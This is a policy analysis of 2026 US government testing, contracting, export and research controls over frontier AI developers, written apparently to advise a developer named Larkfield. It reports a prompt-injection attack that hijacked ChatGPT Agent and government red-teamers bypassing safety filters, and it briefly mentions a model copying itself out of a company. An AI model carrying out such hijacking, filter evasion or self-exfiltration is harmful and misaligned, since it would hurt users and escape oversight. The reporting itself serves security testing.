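Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as authority for a licensing scheme, but the clause does not stop them from using other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing powers. Later that month, the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

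The order does not offer to protect a developer's weights in return for access. NSPM-11, issued three days later, offers that protection without requesting access. Early access is therefore not a formal condition of protection, and Larkfield would face the same request for access if it turned down all the security help. The two could still be linked informally, because the NSA both reviews the models and holds much of the best intelligence about hackers.

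### What developers get from CAISI

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has a longer public record than the NSA. It has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. The first three signed in May 2026, after CAISI had renegotiated its older agreements, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

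Officials from other agencies can take part in the tests and give feedback through a task force that CAISI runs. The NSA was a member when the government set up the task force in 2024, so a developer that picks CAISI to avoid the NSA has reason to ask who will see the model and the results.

The best evidence of what companies get in return dates from 2025. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says CAISI, working with Britain's AI Security Institute, helped both companies find security problems in their systems. According to OpenAI, CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with hidden instructions to take over the agent's computer for that session and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to. The attack worked about half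 the time. OpenAI's engineers had at first thought other defences made the flaws unusable. The company fixed them within one business day.

Anthropic reported that the government teams found ways to trick the filters that block dangerous requests, including one that led it to redesign part of its defences. It had given them versions of its models with and without safeguards, details of how the safeguards worked, and the scores its filters assigned to their requests. It concluded that testers with this access find more complex flaws. That is plausible, but it also means that developers must reveal more about their systems to get the most useful tests.

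These were real benefits, and the companies had no obvious reason to invent flaws in their own products. But the benefits concern misuse of the products more than theft of the weights. The ChatGPT Agent case is the most relevant to theft, because AI agents also work inside developers' own networks, and an outsider who hijacked one of those agents might reach more valuable files. Neither company described giving the testers its weights, so a developer can get this kind of help without handing over its weights.

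The agreements are not public. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original ones with OpenAI and Anthropic did not require the government to publish anything about its tests. Outsiders therefore know that officials had access and that companies fixed some flaws, but not what each side promised about storing the results.

### What is known about practice

Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the voluntary framework was ready by the August 1 deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. CBS News reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

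*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a Chinese-language account, describes a closed meeting on August 4 where officials showed the terms to more than ten companies. Participants were still discussing whether to meet again to settle the details, and no single official was in charge of the programme. Officials told the companies that the programme would exclude open-weight models for now. A developer that publishes a model's weights has none to keep secret, but the model could be just as useful to hackers, so the exemption leaves a large gap in the review.

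In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models". He did not disclose whether any developer had provided an unreleased one, and Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operating. The remarks are good evidence of the agency's ambition because he made them on the record.

In December, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He named no source, model or date for this, but he had spent the week talking to people in Washington and San Francisco and may well have heard it from officials or developers. "Pulled back" could include the two Anthropic models from June, which were already in use, and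 readers cannot tell how many other cases there were. The claim deserves to be taken seriously, but it does not establish that the NSA has a veto.

CAISI has done 40 evaluations, so VandeHei's claim that the NSA is the only federal agency able to test top models looks too strong. VandeHei's article also reports that developers told the NSA and CAISI about unexpected progress in mathematics that might help to break encryption, and that officials then asked them to pause the work. If this is true, the government is learning about research as well as finished models.

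Other evidence suggests that "voluntary" understates the pressure on developers. 高 reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners in June at the government's request, and that officials approved them one by one, although the order describes choosing partners together. Jessica Ji, the Georgetown University analyst, told the same outlet that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers its model a national security risk. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that the White House also publicly urged Meta that June to join the reviews, in which OpenAI, Google and others were already taking part.

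There appears to be no public example of a company refusing a review and releasing its model anyway, which would be the best test of whether refusing has consequences. Until there is one, Larkfield should treat the review as negotiable but probably unavoidable, at least for a model that is very good at hacking.

### Inspectors inside companies

The Pentagon's Defense Contract Management Agency already has offices at major suppliers' plants, where employees check the work against the contract, track costs and delays, and decide whether to accept the finished goods. A standard contract clause lets the government inspect and test what it is buying wherever and whenever practicable, including during manufacture. The supplier must provide reasonable facilities and help at no extra charge.

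Suppliers accept these inspectors as a contract term, and the inspectors examine goods the government has ordered. Larkfield makes the same model for everyone, so an inspector who watched its development would also see its plans for every other customer. Nuclear power plants are a closer comparison, because they sell to the public and must admit inspectors by law. The US nuclear regulator normally stations at least two inspectors at each site and limits how many years they can stay, so that they do not grow too close to the operator.

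Congress is considering something similar for AI. In November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It includes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed in December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two rival proposals. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

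| Proposal | Who would test the models | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

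The SAFE evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, as well as before release. Testing this early makes sense because a model can help with research, or try to copy itself outside the company, long before any customer sees it. It would also give officials their earliest view of a company's best work. Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months, by which time free models might have overtaken the ones that worry Congress today. Hashim and colleagues also write that MONITOR's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, a law might leave developers better off in one respect, since they could read the rules and perhaps challenge a decision.

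The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes an earlier draft that applied to frontier developers with revenues above $500 million and relied on private auditors licensed by CAISI. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first version of the bill on July 23, with four cosponsors from both parties. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. Anthropic has circulated its own draft. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judges that draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably likely to make it harder to stop a dangerous release. None of these proposals is law, so for a developer deciding today they are a guide to what it may later have to accept.

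### Private evaluators as an alternative

Developers can also give private evaluators access to unreleased models. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI let the group that became METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examine early versions of Claude and GPT-4 before their release. The testers could not train GPT-4 further, so they had much less access than someone holding the weights.

Private evaluators do not spy on foreign networks or want the model for military operations, so they do not have the NSA's conflict of interest. But they have no secret intelligence, cannot run the NSA's classified test and must leave if the company asks them to. They may also be easier to hack than an intelligence agency. A foreign service that cannot get into a developer's network could try the laptops of a small non-profit whose role is public. Larkfield should have such evaluators work on Larkfield's machines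 and leave their notes there.

The government now encourages external safety audits. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with a White House task force to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting the news site Semafor, calls the agreement nonbinding. A company that already has credible auditors can argue that officials do not need to duplicate their work. This argument is good for general safety checks but weak for secret tests of hacking ability, which a private auditor cannot perform.

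### Europe's published powers

The European Union's approach is more forceful, and its rules are public. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check whether its developer obeys the law or to investigate serious risks. It can demand access through the company's service or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights, but this wording may be broad enough to cover them. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

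When the European Commission demands access to a model, it must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the fine in court. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026.

The EU's main threshold is also public. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a number that a developer can work out before training begins. Larkfield cannot work out in advance how its models will score on the NSA's classified test. But computing power is a crude measure, and publishing a test of hacking ability might help developers train models to score just below the threshold, so the US government has some reason to keep the test itself secret. That reason does not apply to the confidentiality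 terms or the names of the agencies that may see a model.

European officials must ask only for data that is strictly necessary, protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it. An American agreement could usefully copy these duties. The Act does not entitle developers to intelligence about foreign hackers in return, and its powers mainly cover models on the European market. Larkfield could therefore keep an unreleased model largely out of the Commission's reach by not launching it in Europe, but it would give up the customers there.

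## Government control over use, release and research

A government can examine a model and still let its developer decide who uses it and for what. In 2026 the US government tried to take over some of those decisions. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's models, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign customers and staff, and the NSA asked three developers to stop a line of research. Losing control in these ways could harm Larkfield much more than clearances or security inspections would. Larkfield therefore needs to know whether governments make such demands as part of helping to guard weights or make them regardless.

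### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's answer

The US armed forces began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work, but its contracts still banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion.

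The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might let someone spy on or sabotage government systems. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that he also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell to the Pentagon and rent computers to Anthropic. If they had taken the announcement literally, Anthropic could have lost the machines that hold its weights.

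Hegseth made a formal finding on March 3, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, which Anthropic (2026) names in its appeal brief.

| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A defence purchasing law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | A 2018 law on government supply chains (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
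| Whose interference counts as a risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Early ruling | On March 26 the judge suspended the designation | On April 8 the judges let the exclusion continue |
| Main ruling | Unlawful (August 27) | Lawful, by two votes to one (September 25) |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government's record was "slim". Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that she found no meaningful threat to national security and called Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation".

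*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that a ruling in Washington lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in military work. The ruling did not restore the much wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. In April, the judges had weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

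On October 13 Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress requires (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the rehearing because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

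The Pentagon has a good argument for controlling how the military uses AI models. A commander who plans an operation around a model has to know that it will work, and voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Thayer (2026) makes this case for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control of lawful military uses.

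Anthropic feared that its models would be used in autonomous armed drones or mass surveillance. A promise to obey the law does not settle that worry, since a use can be lawful only because legislators have not yet considered it. For example, American agencies can often buy personal data from brokers that they would need a warrant to collect themselves, and an AI model could combine such data on millions of people at very little cost.

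The Pentagon could have addressed its concern by ending the contract and buying from someone else. It has a much weaker case for also trying to punish Anthropic's other customers and partners. The clause on lawful use was a contract term, while the designation and the president's instruction were unilateral orders. None of these concerned guarding weights, but the dispute weakens the assumption that Larkfield can escape a bad contract term by giving up the sale. Anthropic was ready to give up a contract worth perhaps 2% of its annual revenue, and the government's response threatened far more than that. A developer whose models the military has never used would probably be in less danger, since the Pentagon would have nothing to remove.

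### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out, and published extracts in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", essentially the wording Anthropic had refused, but adds limits.

OpenAI names three uses it will not support: mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It relies on technical control as well as the contract. The models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates the software that screens requests, and its engineers with security clearances work alongside the users. OpenAI does not supply versions without safeguards or put models on devices such as drones.

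On March 2 OpenAI and the Pentagon amended their agreement to ban intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, expressly including tracking them with purchased data. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. Within days, OpenAI had therefore obtained an explicit limit on one of the practices that a promise of lawful use does not rule out.

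The limit on weapons is looser, because it bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". Where none of these does, OpenAI has to rely on its cloud-only rule instead. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force at signing, even if those change later. But the extracts give a version date only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and otherwise refer to "applicable law". Whether later changes apply could matter soon, because NSPM-11 told Hegseth to update that directive within 90 days and to review it every year.

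OpenAI said it signed because it thinks the armed forces need good AI models and because it wanted to calm relations between the Pentagon and the developers. It asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms and told the government that Anthropic did not deserve the supply-chain label. It also claims that its agreement has more safeguards than Anthropic's original one. Outsiders cannot check this claim because neither contract is fully public.

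The remedy is also fairly weak. OpenAI says it can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms, as it could with any other contract, but after Anthropic's experience, a developer would hesitate to do so.

### What NSPM-11 asks of suppliers

Three months later, the White House adopted a general policy to address the Pentagon's concern about control. Section 2(c) of NSPM-11 directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that military missions depend on. The agencies are to do this "through contractual clauses or other means". The stated aim is to protect the armed forces, and the memorandum refers to a supply chain that nobody can cut off in wartime.

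| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Banned by contract | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control | The Pentagon updates its own directive every year if necessary |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional surveillance, including with purchased data | No unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
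| Control of the running system | The Pentagon feared that Anthropic could alter Claude to block its work | OpenAI runs and updates the safeguards | No supplier may be able to disable or alter the system without approval |

This requirement applies only to developers that sell to these agencies, as a term of their contracts. It is demanding because it limits what the company is able to do. A promise from Larkfield never to switch off the Navy's model would not meet it, because Larkfield would still be able to do so.

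OpenAI's agreement seems to conflict with this policy. OpenAI can update the software that screens the Pentagon's requests, and a stricter filter could block some uses. The agreement and the policy may be compatible if the Pentagon approves each change, but then OpenAI would not have the "full discretion" it says it has over its safeguards.

The policy also makes weights harder to protect. If Larkfield protected a copy on government machines with expiring encryption keys, it could disable the model by refusing to renew them, an ability section 2(c) is meant to remove. An agency could hold the keys itself, but Larkfield would then have to trust the agency's security. Even an urgent repair might have to wait for approval if it changes how the system behaves. The policy forbids only changes the government has not approved, so an agency could approve routine repairs and a longer expiry date in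 advance.

### The order to cut off foreign nationals

The Commerce Department imposed the most drastic restriction on release. On June 12, three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model for general use, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the order as a licence requirement, so Anthropic could ask the department to approve particular users.

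Lutnick's letter referred to "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. That phrase comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department require licences for such technologies. American export law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The law can therefore stop a foreign engineer in San Francisco from using a model the engineer helped to build.

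The Commerce Department can notify a single company that it needs a licence without first writing a general rule, as it did in 2022 when it told Nvidia to get licences before selling its most advanced AI chips to China. Congress has also exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the usual court review of government agencies. A company can still argue that an export order violates the Constitution, but it has fewer ways to challenge the order than Anthropic had in its dispute with the Pentagon.

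Officials worried that hostile users might exploit a way round the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that rival systems, including OpenAI's, could do the same things. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports, citing unnamed people close to the matter, that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested and approved Fable days before its release. If this account is right, a developer cannot treat a successful government test as a guarantee that it may keep selling the model.

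Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign customers from its American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. More than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift the ban, writing that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. The executives had a commercial interest in getting the models back, but they would also have to repair their companies' software without them.

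The department authorised release to specific trusted partners in June, according to the title of a note by the law firm Mayer Brown that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. After a G7 meeting that month, Trump said that Anthropic was no longer a threat to national security, and the company and the White House began working on a way to judge how serious a model's flaws are. There appears to be no public account of when the department lifted the order for everyone else, or of anything Anthropic promised in return. This gap matters because a company that needs its main product back on sale may accept terms it would otherwise refuse.

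There is no reliable figure for the cost. Anthropic lost sales of two new models while it was preparing to go public, and foreign customers learned that an American official could cut them off overnight. RUSI argues that this will push other countries towards building their own models or using open-weight Chinese ones. That effect could outlast the lost sales, though governments already had reasons before June to want their own models.

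An order like this could be even more disruptive inside a company. Export rules normally treat permanent residents like citizens, so the order would affect fewer of Larkfield's researchers than a clearance requirement would, but those affected could still include people in charge of essential work. If some of Larkfield's security engineers are foreign nationals covered by the order, they also couldn't use Larkfield's best model to look for weaknesses in its own network.

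The order was unilateral, and its stated purpose was to control who could use the models. The week before, Senator Jim Banks had asked officials to consider how the country could stop China from stealing model weights, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). Removing foreign employees' access might have closed off a few routes for insiders to steal weights, but the order gave Anthropic no help against hackers.

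### The pause in cryptography research

Cryptography is the mathematics that secures payments, messages and software updates. During 2026, AI models became good enough to find weaknesses in it, and the NSA, whose work includes breaking codes, became interested in what developers were discovering.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of Reuters' two unnamed sources said Anthropic had been waiting since October, and both said Google's work had almost stopped in November. A few days earlier, the *New York Times* had reported that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).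 The companies do not seem to have stopped all cryptography research, because Anthropic published papers on a separate branch of the field at the end of November.

The NSA has also sent the companies proposals for longer-lasting rules. People in the AI industry would need government clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the agency would see any significant findings first, and developers would limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

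Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a podcast on December 6 that encryption was a special case, and that the decision about "who sees what when" was one "the government correctly has decided they get to make". His remarks are good evidence of how OpenAI wants to deal with the government, but weaker evidence that the rules are wise, since his company depends on the government's goodwill in many other matters.

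A day earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had issued a more guarded joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had promptly told the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They supported the NSA's call to move quickly to newer encryption without these weaknesses, and promised to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. But they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs" and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads this as opposition to limits on American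 research. The companies can accept the government's authority and still argue that it should let them continue.

The government's best argument for a short pause is that it could give banks and software makers a head start on fixing a serious weakness found by a model. They need months or years to replace the affected encryption, and anyone who learns the method in the meantime can use it against them. VandeHei adds that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. He also reports that the NSA warned the public sooner than the companies had expected, which is some evidence against the suspicion that the agency wants to keep such weaknesses for its own spying.

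That suspicion is still reasonable, because a first look would let a code-breaking agency use a finding before anyone repaired the weakness. The reported proposals set no limit on how long the agency could wait before telling defenders. Johnson notes that neither the government nor the companies have identified the affected standards.

Other critics doubt that the restrictions can work. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would simply do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that large companies and independent experts think the controls would harm national security. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and mentioned estimates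 that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If those estimates are right for cryptography, and Chinese researchers kept working, the pause has cut the American lead by about two-thirds. But the estimates concern models' general ability, and nobody outside China knows how hard its developers are working on cryptography.

A rule that in effect excludes non-citizens would be especially damaging in a field with so many foreign researchers. The other source said that some foreign cryptographers might be unable to read their own work once the government classified it. They could then take their knowledge to a country that let them use it.

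The pause is currently a request that the companies accepted, and it does not fit neatly into any of the three categories. The proposals will become unilateral orders if the NSA or another agency makes them compulsory, or formal conditions of protection if an agency writes them into a security partnership.

### Earlier attempts to control encryption and inventions

Until 1996 the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case. Techzine's *US blocks Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the treatment of PGP with the June order against Anthropic.

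Software companies often dealt with the rules by selling a weaker product to foreigners. In the late 1990s a typical web browser used 128-bit keys at home and 40-bit keys abroad. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the domestic version took 2⁸⁸ times as many guesses to break. Foreign companies could sell strong encryption themselves, so the rules hurt American sellers more than they hurt determined foreign buyers. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000. A lot of software still supported the weak keys, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could make many browsers and websites, including American ones, use them.

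Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued the government for the right to publish an encryption program, and judges in California accepted that computer code can be protected speech. EFF, the digital-rights group that backed his case, says that restrictions on AI models raise the same concerns and calls export controls "uniquely susceptible to abuse". Bernstein's victories were less final than they sound, because the appeals court withdrew its 1999 ruling to rehear the case and the government changed the rules before the rehearing. They are a better precedent for a researcher who wants to publish a paper than for a company that wants to sell access to a model.

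The encryption controls of the 1990s are good evidence that a government cannot hold back mathematical knowledge for long once people elsewhere can produce it. They are weaker evidence against a pause of a few months. People could copy PGP onto a floppy disk, but the recent discoveries came from unreleased models at a handful of companies, which the NSA can call individually. The controls also denied people protection they needed, whereas the current pause is meant to slow the discovery of attacks.

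Patent secrecy orders more closely resemble the NSA's proposed first look. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep it secret and withholds the patent. The order lasts a year, and the government can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who breaks it risks up to two years in prison. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years, many of them on government-funded inventions.

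In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order after applying for a patent on an encryption device. He and his university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within about two months. His case suggests that public protest can get a weak order withdrawn, but a company that has promised to keep its dealings with the NSA confidential may not be able to protest publicly.

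The patent system gives inventors some protections that the reported NSA proposals lack. The government must issue an order about a particular application, the inventor can appeal, and the law allows claims for compensation. An inventor can also avoid the process by not applying for a patent. A rule covering all significant findings in a field would apply even to work that a company never meant to publish.

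The legal basis for a general clearance requirement is doubtful. The main order on classified information covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. Nuclear weapons are the major exception, because the Atomic Energy Act treats information about their design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private laboratory. Congress has passed no such law for cryptography or AI. The government could try to use export law, as it did in June, or it could gain control of the results by joining the research.

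### Whether protection leads to control

None of these cases directly supports the idea that guarding weights is the first step towards government control, though a developer might conclude that from them. There is no public evidence that the government demanded control over use, customers or research in exchange for protecting anyone's weights, and the dates of the first two cases make such a demand unlikely.

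Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum in February, more than three months before NSPM-11 offered developers security help. Lutnick's order came one week after the offer, when the agencies still had almost four months to set up the partnerships. Turning down the help would therefore not have spared Anthropic either demand. The cryptography pause began around the deadline for those partnerships, so its timing is less informative. But three competing companies stopped work at the NSA's request, and there is no public sign that any of them did so to get or keep protection.

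The government also had the power to act without any such bargain. It acted against Anthropic as a customer in February and under export law in June. Neither action depended on the company having accepted security help, so a developer that refused every briefing and clearance would be just as exposed. Larkfield would gain little independence by turning down useful intelligence about its attackers.

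The risk of theft did play a part in the third case, if VandeHei is right that officials wanted the research to stop partly because they doubted that the companies could keep it from China. An agency with such doubts has a reason to prefer that a dangerous discovery is never made. Strong security can reduce those doubts, at least partly, so it may sometimes help a developer keep control. It would not address the worry that the developer's own customers might use a model to break encryption.

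### Whether accepting help makes refusal harder

Accepting help could still weaken a developer's position in later disputes. An agency that tests Larkfield's defences and discusses threats with its researchers will learn what they are working on, and can then ask them to stop work it would otherwise not have known about. Officials requested the cryptography pause, for example, after the companies told them about their progress. The companies had good reasons to report what they had found, and keeping quiet would have left everyone else exposed. But regular contact with an agency makes such requests easier to make and more awkward to refuse.

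As with other joint research, an agency could classify the results of a small cryptography team that works under the NSA's direction. Larkfield could then lose the right to use or publish ideas its own staff contributed, even though the government could not have classified those ideas if the staff had worked alone.

A company that relies on government warnings for its defence also has more to lose when it disagrees with the government, even if no official threatens to withhold them. Officials could answer calls more slowly or stop inviting its staff to briefings, and the company could not easily prove that this was punishment. RUSI argues that a developer negotiating alone has little leverage, and that shared standards across the industry would make pressure easier to resist. Some evidence supports this, since OpenAI and Anthropic criticised limits on research in a joint statement even though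 each had reason to avoid a quarrel with the NSA.

Close relations with the government can also make it easier for a developer to object. OpenAI got additional wording on surveillance within three days of reaching its agreement. According to the joint statement, the government consulted both companies closely on what to disclose and when. Officials may listen more to a developer they know and may find it harder to describe it as a threat. Familiarity did not protect Anthropic in February, although the armed forces had used its models for two years.

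Anthropic's case suggests that being useful to the government creates more pressure than being protected by it. The Pentagon reacted so strongly because its staff relied on Claude and feared losing it or having it refuse their requests. A government comes to rely on a model in this way when it has a copy on a classified network, not when it helps secure a data centre, and it will not easily let the developer withdraw a model it depends on. Larkfield therefore risks less of its independence by accepting warnings and staff checks than by supplying a model for military operations.

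Too few cases are public to measure how much accepting government protection makes it harder for a developer to refuse government demands. That would require comparing how the government treated refusals by developers that had accepted protection and by similar ones that had declined it. There are only a few frontier developers, and their security arrangements are mostly secret. The one well-documented refusal, Anthropic's in February, led to a severe response that had no known connection with protection. A developer should expect a serious refusal to have damaging consequences whether or not it has accepted protection. It should be most reluctant to accept help that gives an agency legal control over its research or the power to decide whether its models keep running.

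## Negotiating and judging an agreement

Larkfield needs bargaining power to turn down unwanted control over its research and models, and it has quite a lot on security. If China steals its best model, Larkfield loses sales, but the United States loses part of its lead in AI and may later face a rival that has the model. An agency can also send a warning with little effort. The government therefore has a good reason to help without asking for anything in return. A threat to withhold help is not very convincing, since carrying it out would hurt the government.

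### Who needs the agreement more

The government may also want to use the model, which would give Larkfield bargaining power. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos even though the Pentagon, which the NSA belongs to, had blacklisted the company. That week, Anthropic's chief executive met the White House chief of staff and the treasury secretary to discuss government use of the model. This power may not last, because NSPM-11 directs agencies to bring in advanced models from several suppliers, and Larkfield's position weakens as soon as a rival's model is about as good.

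Developers mostly have to fear exclusion from contracts and new orders. Under the interpretation in CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, NSPM-11's rule on ending contracts covers AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free*, describes technology companies pitching safety ideas to the White House to keep federal contracts flowing, while lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". An improvised policy gives officials an advantage in negotiations because a company can't look up the consequences of refusing.

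Larkfield can reduce this pressure by negotiating security separately from any sale, which makes it harder for officials to trade one for the other. It should also sign an agreement before an emergency, because a company that has just found intruders near its weights will accept terms it would otherwise refuse.

### Why a common standard helps

Suppose an agency asks Larkfield and two rivals to let it keep their network logs indefinitely. All three would rather refuse, but officials may favour the first company to agree, and RUSI argues that trusted-partner status could be worth a lot commercially. Each company then has a reason to agree before the others, so all three may end up accepting. If they had already published a standard that limits storage to 180 days, the agency would have to persuade them all to change it.

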